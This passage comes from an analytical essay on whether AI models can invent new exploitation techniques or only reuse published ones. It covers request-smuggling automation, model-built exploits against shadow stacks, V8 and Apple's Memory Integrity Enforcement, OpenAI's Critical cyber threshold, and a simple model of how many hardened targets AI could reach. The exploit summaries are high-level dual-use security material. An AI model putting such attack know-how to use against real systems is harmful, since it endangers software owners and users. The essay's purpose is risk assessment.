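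The triggers and the dangling-byte technique contradict premise 3 if Kettle is right that they are new. They don't show that a model can make large conceptual advances unaided, since the model did only part of the work on the best candidate for such an advance.

### Reasons for caution

Kettle designed the search, built the test and decided what was new. His expertise makes him a good judge of whether a technique was already public, but he can't know what attackers keep to themselves, and he was judging his own project. His role in designing the search is a more serious objection, because the HTTP Terminator follows a research method that he developed over many years. Without such a method, a model might have produced only the stale ideas he got from his first prompt.

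But premise 4 of the ceiling argument requires human inventors to supply the technique, and Kettle supplied a way of looking for techniques. He only had to build the system once, and it can keep combining triggers indefinitely. He has also published its source code, so someone with much less experience can now run it, though they may miss the kind of oddity he followed up.

Request smuggling also suits automation unusually well. A test takes a few requests, thousands of sites are available, and the RFCs supply more ideas than the system could use. Kettle advises researchers who don't want to compete with AI to choose subjects where automatic evaluation is extremely difficult. In Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026), Kara Sprague names flaws that depend on how a business operates, such as a refund process that someone can abuse.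 Her company makes its money from human researchers, so she has a reason to stress what they do better, but her example is fair because no general test can tell an abused refund from a legitimate one without information about what the business intended.

Attacks on browsers and kernels have good automatic tests of final success, but they often lack the easy early signal that Kettle had. A single request can reveal a desync, while a memory exploit may give no useful feedback until several steps have worked. His results are therefore better evidence about other network protocols than about getting past a browser's mitigations.

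PortSwigger also has a commercial interest, since it sells Burp Suite, a widely used set of tools for testing websites. Help Net Security's *PortSwigger introduces Burp AT for agentic AI security testing* (2026) reported the public beta of its AI product, Burp AT, on July 30, days before Kettle's talk at the Black Hat conference. Risky Business' *Sponsored* (2026), an interview in May, had already promoted the research and the plan to build it into Burp Suite. The HTTP Terminator is not part of Burp AT, but some of its discoveries reach customers through that product. A finding that AI is powerful and works best with an expert also suits a company that sells AI tools to experts. The patched Apache flaw is good evidence that the system finds real vulnerabilities, but it doesn't show whether the techniques were new.

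Independent replication would help most. Arnolfo and Mariani got the triggers to work on more sites, but they were Kettle's collaborators and were using his findings, so they did not test whether another team's system would invent anything. The source code is public, so another group could give the system a different set of standards and have outside experts judge the results.

The nearest independent case is a different kind of attack, one that knocks web servers offline. TechRadar's *OpenAI's Codex helps discover HTTP/2 Bomb DoS attack* reports that the security firm Calif found it using OpenAI's coding agent. The attack combines two known methods, one that makes a small request expand inside the server and another that keeps the connection open so the server can't free the memory. A home computer could tie up 32 gigabytes of memory on some servers in about 20 seconds. Calif says the attack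 works on NGINX, Apache, Microsoft's IIS and other major servers, so combining two published ideas was enough to threaten a large part of the web.

PentesterLab describes two more projects where people had to set the direction. The security firm elttam found six ways to run code on Flowise, a tool for building AI applications. Its researchers got much more from models by pointing them at a promising area than by asking them to find subtle bugs on their own. Calif used Codex to speed up a long attack on WordPress, but a person still had to know which primitive should be possible next.

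## Have language models beaten memory defences in ways nobody had published?

Beating a defence against memory corruption is a harder test of invention than attacking a web server, and a few exploits from 2026 come close to passing it. GPT-5.2 and Claude Mythos Preview each used a method that a specialist had never seen published. The security firm Calif used Mythos Preview to beat one of Apple's strongest defences, although Calif's own experts supplied some of the ideas. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra broke into hardened systems, but has not described how.

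### A way around the shadow stack

In Heelan's hardest task, GPT-5.2 got around a shadow stack by chaining function calls through the clean-up routines that a program runs as it exits. A shadow stack protects only return addresses, so the exploit did not have to break it. Control-flow integrity might have caught the calls, but Heelan had applied its strict form to the interpreter, and the clean-up mechanism belongs to glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The exploit therefore seems to have used a gap in how the defences were deployed, which fits Heelan's description of the exploits.

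The way of chaining the calls may still have been new, since Heelan found no written example. If professionals already knew it, as he suspects, GPT-5.2 found a technique that nobody had written down, which passes the test suggested by the unnamed researcher in the Ptaceks' essay. In Boden's terms, the model would have been psychologically creative but not historically creative. Alternatively, GPT-5.2 may have read a description that Heelan missed. He published the exploit and the agents' raw data, so anyone who recognises the method can point to an earlier source.

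Heelan didn't suggest the route, but he closed the easier ones, which left the agent looking for something unusual. This doesn't make the result artificial, because the makers of hardened products also try to close the easier routes. Many Linux programs share glibc's clean-up mechanism, so an attacker facing a shadow stack elsewhere could try the same idea. That would make it a technique rather than a single exploit, but Heelan tested it only on a small interpreter.

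### A plan that experts had rejected

The second unpublished solution came from ExploitBench's tests on V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine. People had already written exploits for one of the bugs, CVE-2023-6702, including an entry in v8CTF, Google's reward programme for attacks on V8. The public exploits depended partly on luck, but Mythos Preview wrote one that worked nearly every time. Cheng and colleagues point out that a real attacker may get only one attempt, so stability matters a lot in exploits that people buy and sell.

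Seunghyun Lee, who helped create ExploitBench, recognised the plan behind the exploit. He had privately discussed it with the person who wrote the v8CTF entry, and they had "quickly dismissed" it as too complex. Lee said the model carried it out flawlessly, even though no public information was available on that specific technique.

The idea was not historically new, since at least two people had already had it, but they had lacked the patience to carry it out or had misjudged whether it was worth the trouble. Agents may therefore be able to use attacks that people abandon as tedious, as well as get past the tedious defences that Payer describes. The resulting techniques could look new to everyone except the few experts who once considered them.

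ExploitBench also gave the model a reason to choose a difficult but reliable plan. Each exploit must succeed in all three test runs, so one that works half the time would pass, on average, only once in eight submissions. A person who needed only one success to claim a reward might sensibly stop at the less reliable version.

Lee is well placed to judge, because he knew both the published exploits and one of the unpublished ideas. But he was assessing his own benchmark, and Anthropic reported his comments about its own model. Neither he nor Anthropic has shown that the plan would help with a different bug. The proven result is a new exploit for an old bug, which ranks no higher than the first of the five levels of novelty. It could rank higher if the plan also works on other bugs.

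Both results count against premise 3 of the ceiling argument, that models only recombine what people have published. However, skilled people already know how to get past the defences involved, so a defence with no well-known bypass would be a harder test.

### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) is probably the best current example. It arrived with the iPhone 17 and protects the kernel and more than 70 other programs. Apple includes it in devices with an A19, M5 or later processor, so it also covers recent Macs.

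Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement* describes three parts that work together. Suppose the photo viewer with the buffer overflow is one of the protected programs.

1. When the viewer asks for memory, the allocator groups blocks by the type of data they will hold. Pictures go in one area and lists of addresses in another. Many attacks depend on getting a program to treat one type of data as another, and separating the types makes this much harder. But the allocator can only separate whole pages of memory, which are 16 kilobytes each on an iPhone, so it cannot protect small blocks of the same type from each other.
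2. Memory tagging protects those small blocks. Neighbouring blocks get different tags, so when the surplus pixels run past the end of their block, the processor sees the wrong tag and stops the viewer. The allocator also changes a block's tag when it reuses the memory, so an attacker can't get in through an out-of-date pointer.
3. The last part keeps the tags secret, because an attacker who learns a tag can forge a pointer that passes the check.

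Earlier tagging was weak because attackers could discover the secret tags. Researchers had shown that speculative execution, the processor feature behind Spectre, could reveal tags on Google's Pixel phones and let attackers bypass tagging in Chrome and the Linux kernel. Apple says it designed its processors so that a tag's value can't affect speculative execution. It also restricted how much the original Spectre attack can reveal. An attacker would typically need at least 25 suitable pieces of code to have a better than 95 percent chance of success.

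Apple also changed when and where the checks happen. The original tagging design, by the chip designer Arm, could report a bad access slightly late, which gave an attacker time to act. Apple's version always stops the program at once. Arm's original also did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global settings, so an attacker could overflow from a tagged block into an untagged one. Apple worked with Arm on a revised design that prevents this.

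Apple's own attack team tested the system from 2020 to 2025. It tried to rebuild real spyware exploits to work under MIE and failed, even when it substituted new bugs for old ones. The team then picked recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to survive and looked for every way of exploiting them. A few harmful effects remained, but Apple judged them too unreliable to build an attack on. According to Calif, Apple's research found that MIE disrupts every public exploit chain against modern iOS, including Coruna and DarkSword.

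Apple acknowledges that some bugs get past its defence. An overflow that stays inside a single block goes undetected, for example, because the whole block has the same tag. Apple calls such bugs extremely rare and says that even fewer would lead to a complete attack. An attacker who found the right bug could still get in without a new general method.

### Calif's exploit for the M5

Calif found a suitable pair within months. In May 2026 it announced what it believed was the first public exploit to corrupt the macOS kernel's memory on a computer protected by MIE. The exploit gives someone with an ordinary user's permissions full control of an M5 Mac. Calif reported it to Apple.

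Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25, Dion Blazakis joined the firm two days later, Josh Maine built the tools, and the exploit was working by May 1. Blazakis appears to be the researcher who described JIT spraying in 2010. If so, the team included one of the few people known to have invented a generic bypass.

Calif says that Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout the development of the exploit. The firm writes that once the model has learned to attack one kind of problem, "it generalizes to nearly any problem in that class". The model found the bugs quickly because they belonged to known classes. MIE was new, and Calif says that bypassing it without human help "can be tricky", so the firm's experts helped with the bypass.

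This division of labour is close to what premise 3 predicts. But Calif wanted to see what experts and a strong model could achieve together, not what the model could do alone, and it never reports leaving Mythos Preview to attack MIE unaided. It also credits the discovery of the bugs to Dang in one place and to the model in another, and does not say who thought of each step in the exploit. A "tricky" task is not necessarily impossible, and Calif sells security expertise, so it has a commercial reason to stress the value of experts.

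It is also unclear how much was new. Calif's exploit is a data-only attack, an approach described in published work since at least 2005. In July the firm described the two bugs in its *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*. One lets a malicious file server make the Mac's kernel treat one type of record as another. The other returns leftover data from memory the kernel did not clear, which can reveal secrets such as addresses. Neither bug is an ordinary overflow or the reuse of an out-of-date pointer, the two errors Apple's explanation of tagging focuses on.

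That suggests Calif got past MIE mainly by finding bugs that MIE handles badly. The firm also wrote in its May post that MIE can be evaded "with the right vulnerabilities". In July, it called the exploit the first public bypass of MIE. Both descriptions can be true, but the method would be a generic bypass, in the sense that Microsoft's bounty rewarded, only if it worked with many different bugs. Calif calls its two bugs "especially, though not uniquely, powerful", so the method may work with some others.

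The full technical report would help to settle this. Calif said in May that the report was 55 pages long, and in July it promised to publish it after presenting the exploit at the Black Hat conference on August 5. In mid-November the report was still not in the list of Apple research on Calif's website, though the firm may have released it elsewhere. The conference audience presumably learned more. Without the report, the exploit is most safely described as a new chain, at the second level of novelty, that may contain techniques of a higher level.

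### The challenge and Kimi K3

Apple fixed both bugs in macOS 26.6. Calif then challenged people, AI systems and mixed teams to write their own exploit before revealing how its own worked. Entrants had to use the same two bugs to gain full control of a modern Mac with MIE switched on. Calif admitted that the challenge was artificial, because there might be easier ways to take over a Mac. It asked what techniques entrants used and whether any would be useful elsewhere.

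Dang publicly invited the security researcher Matt Suiche to try the challenge with Twinkle, an AI agent that Suiche uses for research. Suiche ran the agent on Kimi K3, an open-weight model, which people can download and run themselves. The agent also wrote the account of the attempt, *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026). According to this account, Suiche made no technical decisions and acted more like a reviewer, telling the agent to think harder or that an approach was a dead end. However, telling it that an approach was a dead end sounds like at least some technical guidance.

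In about 43 hours of active work, the agent built a primitive for writing to kernel memory and a limited one for reading it. It also located the kernel's code after each of nine restarts and confirmed the location each time. But it never gained full control. To go further, it had to find the address of data it had placed in memory, and this address changed with every restart. The leak only occasionally revealed enough to find it. The agent had mostly attacked a virtual machine, which was less busy than a physical Mac and left fewer useful pieces of data in memory.

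The agent may have needed a new idea as well as better luck to gain full control. Apple's other defences had already blocked the two most direct routes, and the agent had only untested plans for the last step. Its own explanation, that it was unlucky and the rest of the work needed no insight it had not already shown, is too generous.

It is also unclear how much of MIE the agent faced. According to its account, every mitigation was on, but the list that follows includes only address randomisation, pointer authentication and two other protections, not memory tagging. Calif had asked for an exploit on a real device with all of MIE active.

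Suiche's experiment tested whether an agent could re-exploit two known bugs. Calif had published the location and cause of both flaws, and the agent knew that a working exploit existed, which is a valuable hint. But Calif had kept its method secret, so the agent would have had to find its own route to full control, and that could have involved invention. Its failure shows only that one model did not find such a route in the time it had. Suiche planned to publish a comparison of the agent's reasoning with Calif's solution, but Suiche's list of posts did not include one by September 10.

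### Finishing someone else's technique

Suiche had already given Twinkle a more direct test in June. People kept saying that agents could discover new exploitation techniques, so he asked Twinkle to prove it on one of his own exploits, a 2020 attack on Windows computers with ARM processors. The attack relied on a flaw that Microsoft fixed that year, and he had admitted that his method was less general than the version for ordinary PCs.

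Twinkle reports in *SMBaloo, Part II* that the agent traced the problem to one of the exploit's six steps. The exploit had to find a particular structure in memory, and Suiche had in effect guessed its position from the two cases he had observed. A wrong guess would crash the target. His code could already recognise the structure, but used that check only to confirm the guess. The agent proposed checking a short list of likely positions instead, so the exploit could work on more kinds of computer.

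The agent then studied a current version of Windows to check its reasoning. This confirmed most of the explanation and corrected one of its earlier guesses. But it never ran the improved exploit on a real machine, and it could not be sure that its list of positions was complete. The agent said it had surfaced and finished the technique but had not originated it.

Making an exploit more general is part of inventing techniques, as Shacham showed with return-oriented programming, although his step was far larger than this one. Suiche had told the agent what was wrong and supplied nearly everything it needed for the fix, so the result is a refinement of a known technique, and it is untested. The agent described the result modestly, but its own assessment isn't reliable evidence, whether modest or boastful.

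### What OpenAI's Critical threshold measures

OpenAI classifies dangerous capabilities under a policy called the Preparedness Framework. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, the level above High, for cybersecurity. On September 1, it concluded that Astra had reached Critical. Astra is the first model OpenAI has placed at that level.

A model reaches the threshold if, with no human involved, it can find unknown flaws at every level of severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working exploits for them. It also reaches the threshold if it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

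The first condition requires new vulnerabilities but not new techniques. The second requires a novel strategy, which need not include a new technique. For example, an attacker might combine a stolen password, a known browser method and a documented kernel trick in an order nobody had tried. That could reasonably count as a novel strategy, even though each part was already known.

OpenAI does not say which condition Astra met, but its summary closely matches the first. The summary describes a model that finds unknown flaws and develops ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research at OpenAI, told reporters almost the same thing, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

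OpenAI's evidence included Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, its use of two zero-days in a newer test, and its escape from a hardened browser's sandbox. The newer test covered 20 serious V8 vulnerabilities disclosed between June and August, and Astra exploited them to run its own code far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did. Astra also found several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system and combined them to go from an ordinary user's permissions to full control.

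This is evidence of new vulnerabilities, exploits and chains, which belong to the first two levels of novelty. OpenAI doesn't name the browser or the operating system, or say that any of the exploits used a new technique. Its reviewers may have found no new techniques, or they may not have looked, because the threshold doesn't require it. In its October report on its unreleased model, OpenAI did count the techniques its staff had never seen.

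Astra may also not have met the framework's first condition, which excludes human help. Experts led the browser and operating-system tests, and OpenAI has not described what they contributed. The outside evaluator Irregular did not see successful attacks on fully hardened targets. OpenAI was judging its own model, although its concerns about Astra had already led it to delay parts of the model's development and release.

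If OpenAI's account is accurate, Astra is stronger evidence against the conclusion of the ceiling argument than against premise 3. A model that breaks into hardened browsers and operating systems with known techniques has passed the supposed ceiling without inventing anything.

### Where each case falls

| Case | What was new | Source of the ideas | Judge | Place on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
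| GPT-5.2 in Heelan's hardest task | A way of chaining calls despite a shadow stack | The model, after Heelan closed easier routes | Heelan | Deployment gap, exploited with an apparently unwritten technique |
| Mythos Preview on CVE-2023-6702 | A far more reliable exploit | The model, though two experts had considered the plan | Lee | New exploit for an old bug |
| Calif's M5 exploit | First public kernel exploit of its kind under MIE | Experts and Mythos Preview, in unknown proportions | Calif | New chain, possibly more |
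| Kimi K3 on Calif's challenge | Primitives, but no complete exploit | The agent, starting from published bugs | The agent | No completed result to place |
| Twinkle on Suiche's Windows exploit | A more general version of one step | Suiche's technique and the agent's proposed fix | The agent | Untested refinement of a known technique |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero-days and exploit chains | The model, in partly expert-led tests | OpenAI | New exploits and new chains |

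No publicly described result is clearly a generic bypass that a model invented alone, but few outsiders have been able to attempt one with the strongest models. Anthropic did not release Mythos Preview to the public, and OpenAI initially limited Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. According to Suiche's agent, he used Kimi K3 because other models from the two companies would have refused the Apple project as soon as they read a kernel crash log. Restricted access may therefore explain the shortage of public successes against MIE as much as any lack of inventiveness does.

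## If AI could only reuse techniques, how much would that hold it back?

Even if wider access to the strongest models changed nothing and no model ever invented an exploitation technique, people would still invent new ones, and models could use whatever people published. A simple calculation with made-up numbers can illustrate how many hardened targets AI would then be unable to exploit, and for how long.

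### A model with four numbers

Imagine 100 hardened targets, such as particular browsers, phones and kernels. K of them yield to techniques that are already public. People publish r new techniques a year, each of which opens n more targets, and models can use a technique L months after its publication. If nothing else changes, the number of targets within a model's reach after t months is

K + n × r × (t − L) / 12

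up to a maximum of 100. For the first L months it stays at K.

Nobody has measured these quantities, so the values are only illustrative. Let K be 60, r be 4 and L be three months, and suppose people publish one technique at the end of each quarter.

| Time since the start | Targets in reach if n = 10 | Targets in reach if n = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 60 | 60 |
| 1 year | 90 | 63 |
| 1 year 3 months | 100 | 64 |
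| 5 years | 100 | 79 |
| 10 years 3 months | 100 | 100 |

Models reach all 100 targets in 15 months without inventing anything if each technique works on ten targets, but if each works on only one, they still can't reach a fifth of the targets after five years.

The delay L contributes little to this difference. Cutting it to zero when n = 1 would save three months out of more than ten years. Human attackers who relied on published techniques would also be stuck, and would never be more than one target ahead of the models.

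Secrecy has a larger effect. Suppose n is 10 but inventors publish only one technique a year and share the other three among themselves. Models then need four years and three months to reach every target, while the inventors need one year. If the inventors publish nothing, models stay at 60 permanently. In this simple version, being unable to invent is a lasting handicap only if techniques don't transfer between targets or inventors keep them secret.

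Real techniques vary in how many targets they open. Of the request-smuggling triggers that Kettle's system proposed, one worked on more than 200 websites, and Kettle reports that another, based on an obscure rule about encrypted connections, worked on exactly one. A year in which three techniques open one target each and a fourth opens 37 has the same average as a year in which all four open ten. But in the first year, almost all the targets depend on the fourth technique and on whether its inventor publishes it.

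The model also leaves out exploit chains. Compromising a phone may require one technique for the browser and another for the kernel, so attackers may be unable to use a newly published technique to compromise any phones until the other appears, and then be able to compromise many at once.

Models may also find more targets for each technique. Adapting a published method to another product counts as reuse, and people often don't bother because the work is tedious. A technique that worked on one target for its inventor might work on several once agents have tried it on every similar product.

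### How quickly models turn fixes into exploits

The best evidence on speed comes from vulnerabilities that software makers have already fixed. Anyone who hasn't installed the fix is still exposed. In June 2026, Xiao and colleagues at Anthropic measured how quickly models could exploit such flaws.

Claude Mythos Preview received 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine, but had no access to the internet or the original bug reports. It used 14 of the flaws to crash the unfixed engine and eight to run its own code. The first exploit took just under an hour, and all eight took about 12 hours. For these flaws, Mozilla typically released the corrected browser 19 days after the fix became visible in its public source code.

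The researchers then tried 21 flaws in the Windows kernel, all from after the models' training data ended. Microsoft doesn't publish the kernel's source code, so the model had to compare the compiled program before and after each fix. It crashed Windows with 18 of the flaws and built eight exploits that gave an ordinary user full control, for about $2,000 each on average. The slowest took about 5.7 hours, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours*. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90 percent of an organisation's computers, and forces a restart only on day 11. In 2017, the WannaCry worm struck 59 days after Microsoft fixed the flaw it used.

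These times somewhat understate how long a real attack would take. They count only the fastest of three attempts at each flaw, and the Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's sandbox. A real attacker also has to find victims and get the exploit to them.

Events outside the laboratory suggest that attackers have become faster too. Willison (2026), a programmer who collects such cases on his blog, reports that when developers working with the OCaml programming language shared a fix for discussion in August, a maintainer's website was being probed for that kind of flaw within about ten minutes. In October, news of two serious PHP vulnerabilities leaked two days before the fixes were due. The PHP project released the fixes a day early, but Calif mistakenly published a video of its exploit. Other people's exploits were circulating by the time the fixes came out. Neither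 case shows how much of the attackers' work AI did.

### Learning a technique takes longer than exploiting a flaw

None of these times measures L, the time a model needs before it can use a method that was not in its training data. In Anthropic's tests, the flaws were new to the models, but the methods for exploiting them could all have been in the training data.

A model can learn a new technique in two ways. Its developer can train the next version on the write-up, which takes months. Alternatively, someone can put the write-up in the prompt or let an agent find it on the web, which takes minutes. The second route makes L very short if one reading is enough for the model to use the technique.

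No public test seems to have given a model a write-up of a technique published after its training cutoff and asked it to attack hardened software. *CVE-Conditioned Exploit Generation with LLMs* (2026) varies how much context a model receives, but the context is about a known vulnerability.

Kettle's test of whether models could rediscover his unpublished protocol ruler comes closest. Given a hint about a related trick, older models never succeeded, but newer ones sometimes did. The older models failed because they focused on the wrong feature of the example. A complete write-up should be easier to work from than a hint, but a model that has read how a technique works on one product could still make the same mistake when attacking another.

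Long exposure in training doesn't guarantee that a model can use a technique either. People have published heavily on request smuggling since 2019, yet Kettle found that even the strongest models made beginners' mistakes when they tried to exploit it. In Anthropic's Windows test, Claude Opus 4.8 several times gained the ability to read and write kernel memory and located the kernel, but it never combined these into full control. Mythos Preview did so for eight flaws. L therefore depends on the model as well as the technique, and a better model may be able to use a technique that a weaker one can't.

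Such improvements also spread to other developers' models. Willison quotes a September report in which Anthropic tested models on 100 exploitation tasks. GLM-5.3, an open-weight Chinese model, took full control of the program's execution in 4 percent of attempts, compared with 6 percent for Mythos Preview. Claude Opus 4.6 and the previous version of GLM never succeeded. About half a year after Anthropic described Mythos Preview, people could download a model that came fairly close to it on this test.

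A better experiment would give half of the agents the write-up of a technique published after the model's training data ended. All of the agents would then attack several products that the write-up doesn't mention. The difference between the two groups' results would show how much the model learned from the write-up, and the number of products it broke into would give an estimate of n.

### How well secrecy works

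In Matt Suiche's attempt at Calif's challenge, his agent had information about both flaws but not Calif's secret technique, and it never gained full control of the Mac. One attempt with one model is weak evidence, but it fits the idea that knowing about a flaw doesn't give an attacker the technique for exploiting it.

Calif withheld its method for about three months while Apple prepared fixes, so no model could have read about whatever was new in it during that time. Calif also says Apple's kernel is such a hard test for AI partly because there is little public discussion of exploitation techniques.

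Keeping a vulnerability secret offers less protection than it used to, because many people now point similar models at the same code and find the same flaws. Researchers customarily give a software maker up to 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it. The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes* reports that security researcher Himanshu Anand argues this custom rests on outdated assumptions, including that the person who reports a flaw is probably the only one who has found it.

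If models can't invent techniques, they can't independently rediscover secret ones. Only other people can, as Forshaw and Garnier did when they separately found variants of the same Windows bypass. Secrecy would therefore be more effective for techniques than for flaws.

But secret techniques can still become known when someone captures an exploit that attackers are using, and the Coruna iPhone kit became public by accident. A model can study the techniques in a public kit like that even if nobody has written a paper about them.

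AI might also make inventors more secretive, since publishing a technique now gives it to every capable model. An opinion article in SC Media argues that researchers shouldn't withhold working exploits, because defenders need to understand how an attack works to stop it. If researchers decide to withhold them, r could fall even while the number of inventions rises.

### Whether defenders can close a technique first

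Defenders read the same publications as attackers and may make a technique useless before models learn it. Suppose they close each technique everywhere D months after publication. Models can then use it only between month L and month D. Once the process has settled down, the number of extra targets open to them at any time averages

n × r × (D − L) / 12

provided that D is longer than L. With n = 10, r = 4, L = 3 and D = 9, this comes to 20, so models can reach 80 of the 100 targets and never get further. If they could use techniques immediately, they would reach 90. If defenders also needed only three months, models would stay at 60. A short L is therefore worth much more to attackers when defenders are quick than when techniques stay open for years.

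According to SC Media, security companies can feed a published exploit to an AI model and within seconds get rules for detecting it. But a rule that recognises one exploit may miss the same technique applied to a different flaw.

Blocking the technique itself usually takes far longer. Defenses against Java gadget chains and return-oriented programming, for example, were delayed for years. The cryptographer Matthew Green, whom Willison quotes, similarly thinks AI can produce surprises in encryption orders of magnitude faster than people can replace encryption standards.

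Defenders are also short of time. In *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, Stanley (2026) wrote that the flood of reports had left the open-source projects he helps coordinate "bursting at the seams". The maintainer of rclone, a file-copying program, said in August that the project had dealt with more than 40 security reports in a month, after about 20 in its first ten years. Roughly three-quarters contained something worth looking at. Willison says similar reports were the main reason the annual release of PostgreSQL, a database, was delayed by two months. Maintainers busy fixing individual flaws have less time to redesign their software so that whole techniques stop working.

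Fixing flaws helps in another way, because every technique needs a flaw to start from. Anthropic says that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. If defenders remove flaws faster than attackers find them, K falls even though every technique still works in principle.

New defences can lower K more directly. If defences put five targets a year out of reach of known techniques, and people publish four new techniques a year that open one target each, models lose one target a year. With n = 10, each technique opens ten targets, so models gain 35 a year until they run out of targets. Models gain targets only when new techniques open more each year than new defences close.

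Xiao and colleagues recommend moving critical software to memory-safe languages and adding mitigations that stop whole classes of exploit. Their examples of such mitigations are Control Flow Guard and shadow stacks, but attacks that change only data get past both. Memory-safe languages and memory tagging should lower K further because they act earlier in an attack.

### Whether AI makes people more inventive

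Models that invent no techniques could still help people invent more, by testing ideas, reading unfamiliar code and building tools. If that help doubled r from 4 to 8, reaching all 100 targets would take 9 months instead of 15 when n = 10, and 5 years and 3 months instead of 10 years and 3 months when n = 1.

Striking examples include shared-parser confusion, which Kettle and his system discovered together, and Calif's five-day Apple exploit. In September Calif announced WeWorm, a demonstration worm that spreads between phones through WeChat calls, even if nobody answers them. Calif says its team, working with AI, found the flaw and wrote the first exploit in about two days, then built the worm in another week. It estimates that this would once have taken a larger team months.

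Calif's *$ cat bugs.txt* (2026) lists at least seven pieces of research from mid-June to August, on targets including Chrome, WordPress and FreeBSD. That is a lot for a small firm, but most of it concerns particular vulnerabilities and exploits, and a team can produce exploits much faster without producing more techniques. Calif also has not published a comparison with its output before it used AI.

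PortSwigger's annual list gives a rough count of new web hacking techniques over several years. The community nominated 121 pieces of research for 2024. Kettle says in *Top 10 web hacking techniques of 2024* that 103 remained after he removed entries that were out of scope, from the wrong year or not innovative. The 2025 list received only 63 nominations. Kettle suggests that AI may have distracted people, and notes that 63 is close to the figures for 2022 and 2023.

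So AI had not visibly increased the supply of web techniques by the end of 2025. The 2026 list will be more informative because the strongest models for this work appeared that year, though nominations also depend on how many people take part. The list will also miss techniques that inventors keep secret, so the number of nominations could stay flat even if AI helps people invent more.

### When the limit would matter

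Being unable to invent techniques would hold AI back in practice if known techniques no longer worked on most hardened targets and new ones rarely worked on more than one product. It would also hold AI back if defenders routinely blocked techniques before models could use them, or if the few people who can invent techniques stopped publishing. Apple's newest devices are the most plausible current example. Apple says its new memory defence defeated the spyware exploits that the company tried to rebuild, and the people who know how to attack such devices publish little.

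For most other software, being limited to known techniques probably wouldn't hold AI back much. Few of the attacks that investigators have analysed needed a new technique, and redesigning software to stop a published one has usually taken years. One widely useful technique can also make up for many that work only once. I'm least certain whether models can use a technique soon after reading about it, but since defenders usually take years to respond, even a delay of a year or two would leave models plenty of time.

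Being limited to known techniques also matters less to an attacker who can choose the target. A criminal group that wants money can attack any of the 60 targets that known techniques open, and loses little by ignoring the other 40. A government that wants to read one dissident's messages must break into that person's phone. If the phone is among the 40, the limit protects the dissident from anyone who depends on published techniques, but not from a spyware company that has invented its own.
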